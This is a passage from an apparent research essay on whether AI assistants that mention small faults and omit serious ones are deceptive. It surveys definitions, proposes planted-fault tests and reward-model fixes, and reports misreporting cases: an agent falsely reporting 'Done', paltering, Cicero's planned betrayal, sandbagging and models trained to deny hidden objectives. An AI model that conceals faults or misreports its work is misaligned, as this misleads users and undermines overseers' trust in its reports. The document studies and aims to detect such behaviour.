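Foreseeing a false belief is also different from intending one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy someone else's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. Likewise, an assistant might leave out the useless test only to keep its report short, while foreseeing that the user will draw the wrong conclusion. Lawyers also have a broader notion, indirect intent, which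 covers almost certain side effects.

Whether the omission counts as deception can depend on whether you examine the finished model or the training process. Ward and colleagues test for intent by asking whether a system would change its behavior if an outcome were guaranteed in advance, and they acknowledge that this test attributes intent to a very broad range of systems. A finished model that would write the same report even if acceptance were guaranteed would not count as intending acceptance. The training process might, because training would not have made the omission more common if graders had given every report full marks. The omission could therefore exist because it won approval in training, even if the model was not seeking approval when it wrote the report.

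### Definitions based on effects

Biologists face a similar problem with animals. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. Few people would say that the firefly plans to create a false belief, but the flash works only because the male mistakes it for a signal from a female of his own species.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) adapts a definition of deception from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki, who study animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true, but X is false. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withheld signals, partly because most of the encounters they study, such as fights and mate choice, are not cooperative. The paper includes withheld signals because an AI system is supposed to cooperate with its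 user.

In the refund example, a report that lists only one naming slip suggests to the user that nothing worse is wrong, so the user sensibly accepts the work. Acceptance benefits the assistant if benefit means a higher reward, one of the measures Kenton and colleagues propose. Because something worse is wrong, the omission is deceptive, whatever the assistant intended.

Kenton and colleagues separate deception from error by requiring a benefit, but this works poorly for hidden faults. An assistant that doesn't notice its test is useless gets the same acceptance as one that conceals the fact, so both would count as deceptive. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, avoid this by also requiring that the user's belief differ from the system's own. An assistant that believes its test works shares the user's mistake, so it isn't deceptive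 under this definition. But applying the definition requires finding out what the model believes, which the approach was meant to avoid.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as regularly causing false beliefs as a way of promoting something other than the truth. A single refund report that omits a major fault would prove little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns that a model can produce a misleading answer by chance even when it favored the truthful one. A model that omits major faults in report after report, because such reports scored well, fits Park and colleagues' definition, which does not require a goal of producing false beliefs. They also leave open whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals, since they think the practical question is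 whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the opposite view, that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone and that the risk from deceptive AI is "intrinsically intentional". Shkolnikov, whose position is in between, considers the definition by Park and colleagues useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. That seems right for the refund example, where the definition identifies a harmful pattern but doesn't show whether the model overlooked the test, forgot to mention it or hid it.

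### Indifference to the truth

A speaker can also mislead without caring what is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech bullshit in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, while a bullshitter doesn't.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether training on approval makes models indifferent to the truth. In their simulated shop, buyers could see only prices, while an assistant had some information about the products' features. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, in the assistant's role before and after training for user satisfaction. When it had no information about the feature a buyer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterward. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

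They also defined a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked directly in a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it asserts the opposite, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. An index near 0 means that the model's assertions closely follow its beliefs, or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would. An index near 1 means that its assertions and beliefs are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

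The index would probably miss a habit of admitting small faults and omitting large ones. It compares a model's beliefs with its assertions, and the assistant in the refund example believes everything it asserts. A model that misled users only by omission could have an index close to 0.

Paltering, another of their categories, fits the habit better. It means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. In the simulated shop, paltering became both more common and more harmful after training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse buyers' choices turned out when a response contained each kind of bullshit. For paltering, the loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5.

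A language model did the labeling and agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another. Liang and colleagues define paltering as intentional, but a judge who reads only the text can recognize a selective truth without knowing whether anyone meant it to mislead. Their models were also describing products, not faults in their own work.

Liang and colleagues adopt a distinction between hard bullshit, in which speakers hide their real aims, and soft bullshit, in which they are merely indifferent to the truth. The remark about the variable name could be either. It presents the report as an honest account of the work's faults, even if the model includes it only because such remarks score well. But indifference alone would not explain why a model mentions small faults and omits large ones, since admissions unrelated to the faults in its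 work would show no such pattern.

### Four ways to omit the same fault

Different processes could produce the assistant's report. The simplest is that the model did not recognize that the test was useless and would have added a warning if it had.

Alternatively, the model recognizes the problem while writing the test, but this has no effect on the report, which follows a standard pattern of describing the change, giving the test result and adding a small remark. Shkolnikov illustrates how suspicious this can look with a thought experiment in which a system flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two flips are independent.

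Recognizing that a fault is serious could also stop the model from mentioning it. Training may have made the model less likely to mention a fault the more serious it appears, without the model ever considering the user. In that case, the model would have been more likely to comment on the test if the test had been only slightly flawed.

Finally, the model could plan the omission so that the user keeps believing in the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 argument that deceptive action requires this kind of planning, with another person's false belief as a sub-goal. Park and colleagues find a clear example in Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England there. Cicero had planned the betrayal before making the promise, so it could not simply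 have changed its mind.

The definitions classify these possibilities differently:

| What happens in the model | Sahbane and colleagues: intent | Kenton and colleagues: benefit | Chen and colleagues: benefit and differing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not recognize the fault | Not deception | Deception | Not deception |
| It recognizes the fault, but nothing links this to the report | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
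| Recognition suppresses the warning | Deception only if guaranteed acceptance would end the suppression | Deception | Deception |
| It plans the omission | Deception | Deception | Deception |

Park and colleagues' definition would not fit neatly into the table, because it depends on why the pattern exists. If training on approval had produced a model that never examines its tests, even omissions out of ignorance might count as deception.

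### The objection from selectivity

A critic can argue that if recognizing a large fault makes a model leave out the warning, the model already has intent. To admit small faults and hide large ones on unfamiliar tasks, a model has to find a fault, judge how much it would lower the rating and whether the reader would discover it anyway, and write the report accordingly. Ordinary mistakes don't require these steps. A careless cashier sometimes gives a customer too much change and sometimes too little. If the errors always favor the shop, grow when the customer is distracted and return after every correction, people stop calling them errors, even if the cashier never consciously thinks about stealing.

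People can have motives that they hide from themselves. A salesman may never let himself think about a product's defect and still steer every conversation away from it. We usually infer people's intent from what their behavior achieves and whether it still achieves this when circumstances change. By that standard, a model whose omissions reliably protect its rating intends them to do so. Calling the omissions a habit describes how the model produces them but doesn't show that intent is absent. And if intent required an explicit plan, a model could avoid the charge of deception by not writing its reasoning down.

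One reply is that training may have produced the habit that the critic attributes to the model's reasoning. Natural selection matched a moth's wings to the bark of a tree, and the moth intends nothing by the disguise. The model might likewise have acquired the habit without working out anything about its reader.

The model may not need to judge severity either, because a superficial cue, such as the type of fault, could be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's work contains 50 style faults, of which 45 are minor, and 50 logic faults, of which 40 are major. If the model flags 60% of the style faults and 5% of the logic faults, regardless of severity, it flags half of all minor faults but only a ninth of major ones, which would look to a user like careful concealment.

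Cases where a fault's type is a poor guide to its severity would show whether a model relies on type. Two confusingly similar variable names could make a program charge the wrong account, while a logic error might affect only a line in a debugging log. A model that relied on type would tend to mention the dangerous names and leave out the harmless logic error.

This reply fails if the model is still selective within one type of fault, mentioning harmless logic errors and omitting serious ones. It also fails if the omissions depend on the reader, for example if the model mentions the useless test only to users who are about to run the code themselves.

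Varied training makes the reply less plausible too. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels learned to run to the end and ignored a coin placed directly in front of it. Agents trained with coins in many places learned to go for the coin. Coding assistants work on very varied tasks, so a cue as crude as whether a fault concerns style or logic would often be wrong. They can also recognize many serious faults when asked, and training could build on that ability instead.

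Greenblatt's case of the unfinished asynchronous conversion doesn't fit the reply well either. The model described the missing work as an "additive approach" rather than avoiding the subject. Describing it that way takes more than avoiding certain words, unless the model had learned the euphemism from programmers who use it in similar situations.

The objection is therefore serious for a capable model that accurately selects which faults to leave out across many kinds of work, because it would be odd to call that model's omissions accidental. But deceptive intent requires more than accurate selection. A model could mention faults less often the worse they are without taking into account what the user believes. To show that it is trying to create a false belief, you would need evidence that its reports change with what the user already knows or could find out.

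### What the difference means for users and predictions

Leaving a large fault out of a report misinforms the user who relies on it, and a customer waiting for a refund loses the same amount, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Developers therefore have good reason to reduce such omissions before anyone settles the question of intent.

Responsibility may not depend on the model's inner workings either. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been just a report on someone's mental state, and that people applying the law routinely infer or impute it. If they are right, a company might still be liable even if it showed that its model had no plan. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the test for intent to an algorithm's design, and counts an outcome as intentional if the algorithm was designed in order to cause it.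 Developers train on approval to get useful work, so hidden faults would normally be an unintended side effect. Developers who knew about the side effect and ignored it could still deserve blame.

The difference between a habit and a plan matters more when you want to predict what a model will do in new situations. Suppose the user says she will try the refund function on the live payment service this afternoon. A model that left out the test to get its work accepted now has a reason to admit the problem or fix it, because she is about to find out. A model with a fixed habit would probably write the same report as before. On an unfamiliar task, such as drafting a contract, a model whose habit depends on coding cues might mention faults almost at random, while a model that plans could still use its strategy.

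A model's answers to direct questions are harder to interpret. A habit of leaving faults out of reports gives a model no reason to deny them when asked, and the models in Greenblatt's cases readily acknowledged their problems. But a model that left faults out deliberately might also admit them if it expected the user to check.

Changing the situation can also change a model's behavior for reasons unrelated to intent. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioral test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous. Similarly, if a user promises to accept the work and asks for notes "for the next developer", the model might write a fuller report because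 it has learned to write fuller notes for developers, rather than because it no longer gains from silence.

### Whether a habit could become a plan

Further training could turn the habit into a plan to hide faults, but this is conjecture, since no published experiment seems to have tracked selective reporting in this way. As long as graders always miss the same faults, the habit earns as much reward as a plan would. But if developers improve only some graders, the habit loses reward whenever a better grader finds the hidden fault. A model that can tell the graders apart could admit the fault to the better ones and hide it from the rest, and training might favor that model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 already reasoned about what a grader would check, so such a strategy could build on reasoning of that kind.

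Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that countermeasures select for more covert deception. Better grading could also favor honesty. In the earlier numerical example, admitting the useless test earned more reward than omitting it once the grader had more than a 50% chance of finding it. If graders became that good and the model couldn't predict which graders would check, honest reports would earn more than either the habit or the plan. The CoinRun results show that varied training can produce agents with different aims, but the results come from a simple game and compare agents with different training histories.

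A plan might also turn into a habit. A model could at first leave out serious faults after reasoning about how the user would react. If training also rewarded shorter reasoning, the model might later leave them out without any such reasoning. Someone who examined only the final model would then find no plan, even though the omissions were planned at first.

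## Tests that separate habit from ignorance and intent

A missing warning alone doesn't show why a model left it out. Researchers can learn more by planting faults of known severity in the model's work, then comparing the faults it volunteers with those it can name when asked. Anthropic's summary test for Claude Opus 4.8 already uses flawed work and counts important omissions. A planted-fault test would add minor faults to the same work and ask the model directly about every fault. Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately, but no published study seems to combine them.

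### Planting the faults

The test has five steps:

1. Take finished work that has passed independent checks, such as a refund function with a test that really runs it.
2. Insert several minor faults and one or two major ones, and give each a severity score before anyone reads a report.
3. Present the work to the model as its own and ask for a summary, without asking whether anything is wrong. Repeat this many times, because the wording varies by chance.
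4. Open a new conversation that contains the files but not the report, and ask the model about each fault directly.
5. Ask the same questions about clean copies of the files.

Severity scores can be based on consequences, such as the time it takes to fix a fault. Yang and colleagues measured something similar for claims that users had challenged. The median case took 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time, but one in ten took more than 32 minutes. In one case, an agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. In another, an agent reported "Done" after pushing finished work to the wrong repository, and pushed it to the right one only after the user questioned the report.

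The test should vary the type and severity of faults separately, to show which one the model responds to. Someone also has to check that each planted fault is a real fault. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used a model to recheck an existing collection of supposed lies about multiple-choice questions. The model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the samples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

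Planted faults are not really the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) deals with this by placing the same error either in the model's earlier output or in text from outside. A researcher could also cut off access to the payment service and wait for the model to write a useless test itself. That is more natural, but the researcher has to find the faults afterward and can't choose how many there are.

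Scoring also has to catch euphemisms. One way is to show a reader only the report and ask a question such as "Does the test show that refunds work?" If the reader says yes, the fault should count as unreported, even if the report mentions a stand-in somewhere.

### Counting faults and weighing them

Ordinary recall is the share of faults that a report flags. Severity-weighted recall is the share of total severity:

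$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the severity of fault $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 if the report flags it and 0 if not.

Suppose the work contains nine faults of severity 1 and one of severity 20, and the report flags eight of the minor ones. Its recall is 80% by count (8/10) but 28% when weighted by severity (8/29). A report that flags only the major fault has a recall of 10% by count and 69% by severity.

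A low weighted score alone does not show that a model is selective, because a model that flags 28% of faults at every severity also averages 28%. The evidence of selectivity is the gap between the weighted and unweighted scores, and the size of that gap depends on the severity scale. If the major fault had a severity of 5, the first report would score 57%. Researchers should therefore also publish the flagging rate at each level of severity.

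The weighted score for all the faults measures how much of the damage a report discloses to users. To test the habit explanation, researchers need a separate score for the faults the model recognizes, meaning those it can name when asked. If the model in the example recognizes all nine minor faults but not the major one, its severity-weighted recall on recognized faults is 8/9, or 89%, which shows no sign of selective reporting.

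### What a direct question establishes

Ignorance could explain many omissions. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to their own earlier code, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. These figures measure what the agents noticed while working, so they don't show how many errors the agents would have recognized if shown the right lines.

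A model may also be able to name a fault in a new conversation without having noticed it when it wrote the report. *Self-Correction Bench* uses the term "blind spot" for this kind of gap, where a model corrects an error in someone else's text but misses the same error in its own. The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" to the model's output cut the rate by 89.3%, so those models apparently had the ability to correct their own errors but didn't use it.

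The researcher therefore also needs to copy the original conversation up to just before the report and ask in the copy whether anything is wrong with the work. If the model names the useless test in a new conversation but not in the copy, a blind spot is a better explanation than concealment. If it names the test in both, it could easily have reported the fault, though the question may have prompted a check it would not otherwise have made. Written reasoning from before the report can sometimes show whether the model had already noticed the fault.

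### False confessions

Models also admit to faults they don't have. Cooney and colleagues asked three models 40 questions about each of four traits: inventing citations, avoiding answers that could increase animal suffering, giving overly positive feedback to apparent Anthropic researchers, and promoting themselves. Nobody had trained these models to have the traits, but Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about each one. The two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%.

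The same researchers also questioned a version of Llama that others had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models. It answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?", but ordinary Llama did too, so the answer was not evidence of one. The trained version also claimed a secret objective to take over the world, which it did not have, and denied that anyone had trained it to exploit reward models.

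In a planted-fault test, false confessions can make an honest model look selective. Suppose a model flags every fault it recognizes, and recognizes 80 of 100 minor faults but only 10 of 100 major ones. If it wrongly says yes to 20% of the questions about faults it didn't recognize, the researcher will count 84 minor and 28 major faults as recognized. The model will then seem to have flagged 95% of the minor faults it recognized but only 36% of the major ones. With a false-confession rate of 2.5%, the figures would be 99% and 82%.

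The clean copies provide the baseline for correcting this. Let $h$ be the share of planted faults that the model confirms and $f$ the share of nonexistent faults that it confirms. The share it truly recognizes is then

$$k = \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

For the major faults, $h$ is 0.28 and $f$ is 0.2, so the formula correctly gives 10%. The formula assumes that the model says yes as often to a fault it can't see as to one that doesn't exist. It also gives only a total, so researchers should ask the model where a fault is and what it breaks, since the model is less likely to guess those details correctly.

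The rates for Llama may be much too high for this purpose, because they concern general tendencies, whereas a model can check whether a particular test runs a particular function. OpenAI found that a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to confess its shortcomings was usually accurate, and attributes most of the model's errors to honest confusion.

### What each explanation predicts

With false confessions under control, the three explanations make different predictions:

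| Explanation | When asked directly | Which faults the report omits | After news that a check will find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model does not name the fault | Those it cannot detect | No change |
| Habit | The model names the fault | Those with features that made admission costly in training | Usually no change |
| Intent | The model names the fault, unless denying it seems safe | Those the reader seems unlikely to discover | The model flags the fault more often |

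The news in the last column should change the chance of discovery without making the fault more harmful. If the user says she is about to issue real refunds, even a model unaffected by the risk of discovery has a good reason to warn her. If she instead says that an engineer will try the function on the live service before any customer uses it, she needs the warning less, because the engineer will catch the problem anyway, but the model's silence is more likely to be discovered. If the model then becomes more likely to admit that its test is useless, it is probably responding to the risk of discovery.

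A habit learned from graders can produce the same response. Some graders in training might run the code, and the prompts for the reports they grade might mention an engineer or an automated check. Reports that admitted a useless test would have scored relatively well on those prompts and badly on the others. The model could then learn to admit such faults whenever a prompt contains words like "engineer" or "check", without estimating what anyone will discover.

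Researchers can try to separate words that usually signal a risk of discovery from the risk itself. The message "An engineer will check the formatting" contains "engineer" and "check", but a formatting check won't reveal that a test is useless. The message "The payment company will send us today's list of completed refunds" contains neither word, but the list will show that the test never issued a refund. A model that follows verbal cues should respond more to the formatting message, and a model that estimates its chances of discovery should respond more to the message about the list.

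This may not work for a model trained on many kinds of checks, because it could have learned so many cues that no practical test would distinguish the habit from a plan. Even a clear response to the list would not show whether the model intended to make the user believe something false or only to get the work accepted.

### Finding out whether approval caused it

The tests so far measure how a finished model behaves. To find out where the behavior came from, researchers need to compare models trained differently.

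The simplest test compares checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model from before and after preference optimization. Both versions should report on the same work, with faults planted in it, since training may change how many faults a model makes. Training may also improve its ability to spot faults, so the comparison should use only faults that both versions recognize. If the earlier version mentions naming slips and fails to mention useless tests as often as the later one does, the pattern probably came from human writing or from the curated answers the model imitated.

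A change between checkpoints wouldn't show that rewards for small admissions were responsible, because preference optimization changes many things at once, including the length and tone of reports. To test this, researchers need two training runs from the same reference policy. In one run, the grader sees each report as written. In the other, researchers first replace every remark about a minor fault with a neutral sentence of similar length, so the remark can't affect the score.

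In the earlier numerical model of flagging, the rate for minor faults would rise from 20% to 53% in the first run and stay at 20% in the second. If the rate rose equally in both, something other than the reward for small admissions would be the cause. Only such a comparison can show that approval caused the habit. It would need several runs of each type because training results vary by chance.

The same experiment could show whether admitting a small fault makes the grader less likely to find a large one that the report omits. If the remark about the variable name has no effect on the grader's chance of finding the useless test, the model should flag the test in 3.3% of reports in both runs. If the remark lowers that chance from 40% to 30%, the model should flag the test in 0.8% of reports in the run where the grader sees the remark. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 500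 reports from each run, even ignoring variation between runs.

### Models that act as if they can't see a fault

The test depends entirely on the model's answers to direct questions. A model that deliberately hides a fault might also deny seeing it, and the researcher would then classify the omission as ignorance.

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behavior can rule this out. He describes an agent by the inputs it can and cannot tell apart. If one version of the refund test runs the function and another doesn't, a model that can't tell them apart must respond to both in the same way. If the model claims it can tell them apart, a tester who knows which is which can expose the claim by asking about both, because one of the answers will be wrong.

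A model that can tell two versions of a test apart can still respond to both just as it would if it couldn't, and no behavioral test will then show that it was pretending.

The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- The model's response depends only on how it perceives the current input, including any random seed. It carries nothing over from one question to the next.
- Its imitation of the weaker model is exact. Mahran shows that such an imitation exists, but not that a real model could compute it or would choose to.
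- The model stays the same throughout. Adding noise to its weights or training it further creates a different model, to which the result doesn't apply.

Exact imitation of ignorance would be hard to maintain in practice, because the model would have to avoid using its knowledge everywhere, including in requests that never mention faults. A researcher could ask it to delete the less useful of two test files, or to explain why a refund failed even though all the tests passed. If it reliably keeps the working test, it can tell the two apart, whatever it says when asked. If it chooses at random, it might be ignorant or pretending, so it is easier to prove that a model recognizes a fault than that it doesn't.

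Adding random noise to a model's weights could help with the remaining cases. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and others did this to models instructed to underperform. The noise raised the models' scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability. If noise made a model better at naming faults it had denied seeing, that would be a reason to suspect pretense. However, the experiments measured only benchmark scores and did not test how models report faults.

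Mahran also recommends including a genuinely weak model. A researcher who treats every failure to name a fault as concealment would wrongly accuse that model and could miss one that imitates it perfectly. In the planted-fault test, a smaller model that can't recognize a useless test would show how often these false accusations happen.

### What internal probes add

A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could in principle show whether the model internally represented a fault while it wrote the report. Questioning the model afterward can't establish this.

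Mahran's argument also limits what a probe can show here. If a probe gives different readings for a working test and a useless one, the model's internal activity must differ, but if the readings are the same, the probe may have missed a difference. Some difference in activity is almost guaranteed because the two files contain different text. To show that the model registers uselessness, the probe would have to respond to many useless tests that otherwise have little in common.

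Current probes also do poorly on models whose dishonesty comes from training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to reason about a hidden belief or behavior and then deny it. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median scores of 0.81–0.85 on models that were only told to lie, but 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

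The best of the three weaker detectors measures the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The assistant in the refund example could truthfully answer no. It would be better to ask whether it left out anything serious, but a detector trained on lies might not work for omissions. Because an omission has no words of its own, researchers would also have to choose another point at which to measure activity, such as the end of the report.

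### Test models with a known history

Researchers could check all of these methods on models whose training they control. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* gives an example to follow. At Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users would not want it.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes a model trained on invented articles, memos and research papers about 52 biases of reward models. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The model was then trained to exploit 47 of the biases. It also began to exploit the other five more often, though it had not been rewarded for doing so. A model that only repeated rewarded behaviors would not have done this.

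Marks and colleagues also gave the model several news articles, one of which described a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks. They then asked about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer contained an unnecessary code block. As training progressed, the model exploited new biases more often, which again suggests that it was pursuing high ratings in general.

To study small admissions, a researcher could train one model on documents claiming that graders reward remarks about minor faults and punish remarks about major ones. The researcher would then reward the model for exploiting other biases, but never for selective reporting. If it still began to write selective reports, it would be applying what it had read about graders. A second model would never see the documents but would be rewarded directly for selective reports on a few kinds of code, which should produce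 something closer to a habit. The researcher would compare both with the honestly weak model and a model rewarded for full disclosure.

Other researchers would then run the planted-fault test without knowing which model was which. If they couldn't sort the models correctly, there would be little reason to trust the same test on a commercial model.

Preference optimization seems to be a workable way to build such models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using DPO after the training on documents. Their model also exploited biases that had earned no reward, while a version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not. They found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited quite different biases, which suggests a shared mechanism. But in the original Llama the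 feature was active on many technical subjects, so its activity alone would not prove that a model was pursuing reward.

Some of the test models should also be trained to deny what they are doing. Before such training, Sheshadri and colleagues could get their model to reveal its aim by questioning it persistently. Afterward, it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the aim. A planted-fault test that works only on models that answer honestly would fail on such a model.

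A test model may not have the motive its makers intended. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Some of the models may have learned only to give certain answers to certain questions. To check their own models, Cooney and colleagues used tasks that required the hidden belief without asking about it. For example, a model trained to believe that its user was a woman had to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The two versions behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of such cases.

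Passing the test on artificial models would not guarantee success on ordinary ones. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them the model's aim. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded by finding the small set of documents that described the biases. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed. If a model had learned a habit from many thousands of ordinary comparisons, there would be no such documents to find.

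## Changing the reward so that selective admission stops paying

Developers can change what graders reward without knowing whether a model's omissions are habitual or deliberate. If admitting a large fault lowers the score, training discourages the admission in both cases.

### Auditing the grader

A developer can find out whether a grader rewards selective admission before training any model on its scores, by having it score four versions of a report on the same flawed work. In the earlier numerical model of flagging, where $q$ is the chance that the grader finds the useless test alone, the average scores would be:

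| Report mentions | Score if the remark about the name leaves $q$ at 0.4 | Score if the remark lowers $q$ to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Only the variable name | −0.66 | −0.46 |
| Only the useless test | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Both faults | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The report that mentions only the variable name scores highest whether or not that remark affects what the grader finds. If the remark has no effect on the grader's findings, it adds 0.15 whether or not the report also admits the useless test. If it makes the grader less likely to find the test, it adds 0.35 to a report that doesn't mention the test and 0.15 to one that does. The extra 0.20 is the reward for making the large omission harder to detect. A grader that credits only the first admission in a report would produce the same gap, so the developer should also record how often the grader finds the useless test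 when the report doesn't mention it.

Editing the admission in a report can change other parts of the report too. To address this problem, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model add a feature such as vagueness to an answer, then rewrite the result without it. They compared the two rewrites, which should share any quirks of machine editing. They also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each of five features, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. In an audit of admissions, the human judges would need to know about both faults, because people who read only the report could share the grader's bias.

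A developer who penalizes hidden faults should repeat the audit afterward, because penalties can weaken each other. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, audited a reward for models that search for information and cite what they find. They replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the model had never retrieved. In 6.7% of cases, the best of up to eight such replacements scored at least as well as the original. A stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages reduced that share to zero, but it rose to 3.4% when they added several other penalties, because swapping the citation sometimes avoided one of those. Something similar could happen if a developer penalized hidden faults while another rule still deducted points for describing unfinished work, since a model that left the work unmentioned would incur the new penalty but avoid the old one.

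A result of zero on Liu and colleagues' 593 independent questions rules out a true rate above about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be above zero.

### Correcting the reward model

If the audit finds a bias, the developer can retrain the reward model on edited pairs of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which people had preferred one answer and neither showed the bias they wanted to remove. They rewrote the rejected answer to add the bias, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer people had chosen. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the edited answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

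Retraining reduced disagreement by 22.8 points for vagueness but increased it from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. The reward models had not valued flattery or lists more than people did, so the retraining overcorrected. Nobody knows whether graders overvalue remarks about small faults, so retraining them on the guess that they do could also overcorrect.

Copying the method directly would also teach the wrong lesson. If the remark about the variable name appeared only in rejected reports, the reward model would learn that small admissions are bad. The pairs need to depend on the work itself:

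- When the test is useless, the report that mentions both faults beats the one that mentions only the name.
- When the test is sound, the report that mentions the inconsistent name beats the one that doesn't.
- When the test is sound, a report that calls it useless loses.

A reward model can get all three right only by looking at the test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that could help a developer who doesn't know which biases to look for. Generating explanations for 50 pairs of scores from one reward model yielded six candidate biases. After retraining on similar edits, three reward models improved on two tests of bias.

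Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's list before the reward model scored the answer. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and similar corrections reduced biases related to length and answer position. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

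The correction failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Selective admission is probably more like agreement than like hedging, because the same kind of sentence is useful in one report and misleading in another. If the reward model represents all admissions along one direction, removing that direction would remove the credit for admitting either fault. In the flagging model, this is equivalent to setting the credibility gain $g$ to zero. The rate of flagging the minor fault would fall from 53% to 13%, and the rate for the major fault would fall from 3.3% to 0.5%. Users would see fewer selective reports, but they would also be told about useless tests even less often.

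Shapira and colleagues derive a smaller correction. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every output that shows an unwanted pattern, choosing the amount so that training leaves the pattern exactly as common as it was before. In the notation used here, the amount is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among outputs with and without the pattern. Of all the policies that don't make the pattern more common, the result is the one closest to what training would have produced without the correction. Shapira and colleagues prove this but didn't test the correction in training.

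The required penalty depends on which pattern of report the developer penalizes. If the remark about the name leaves $q$ at 0.4, the developer needs a penalty of 0.17 on selective reports, or 0.20 on every report that omits the useless test.

| Report mentions | Before training | No correction | Penalty for selective reports | Penalty for omitting the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 64% | 45.6% | 78.4% | 37.7% |
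| Only the variable name | 16% | 51.1% | 16.0% | 42.3% |
| Only the useless test | 16% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| Both faults | 4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 10.6% |

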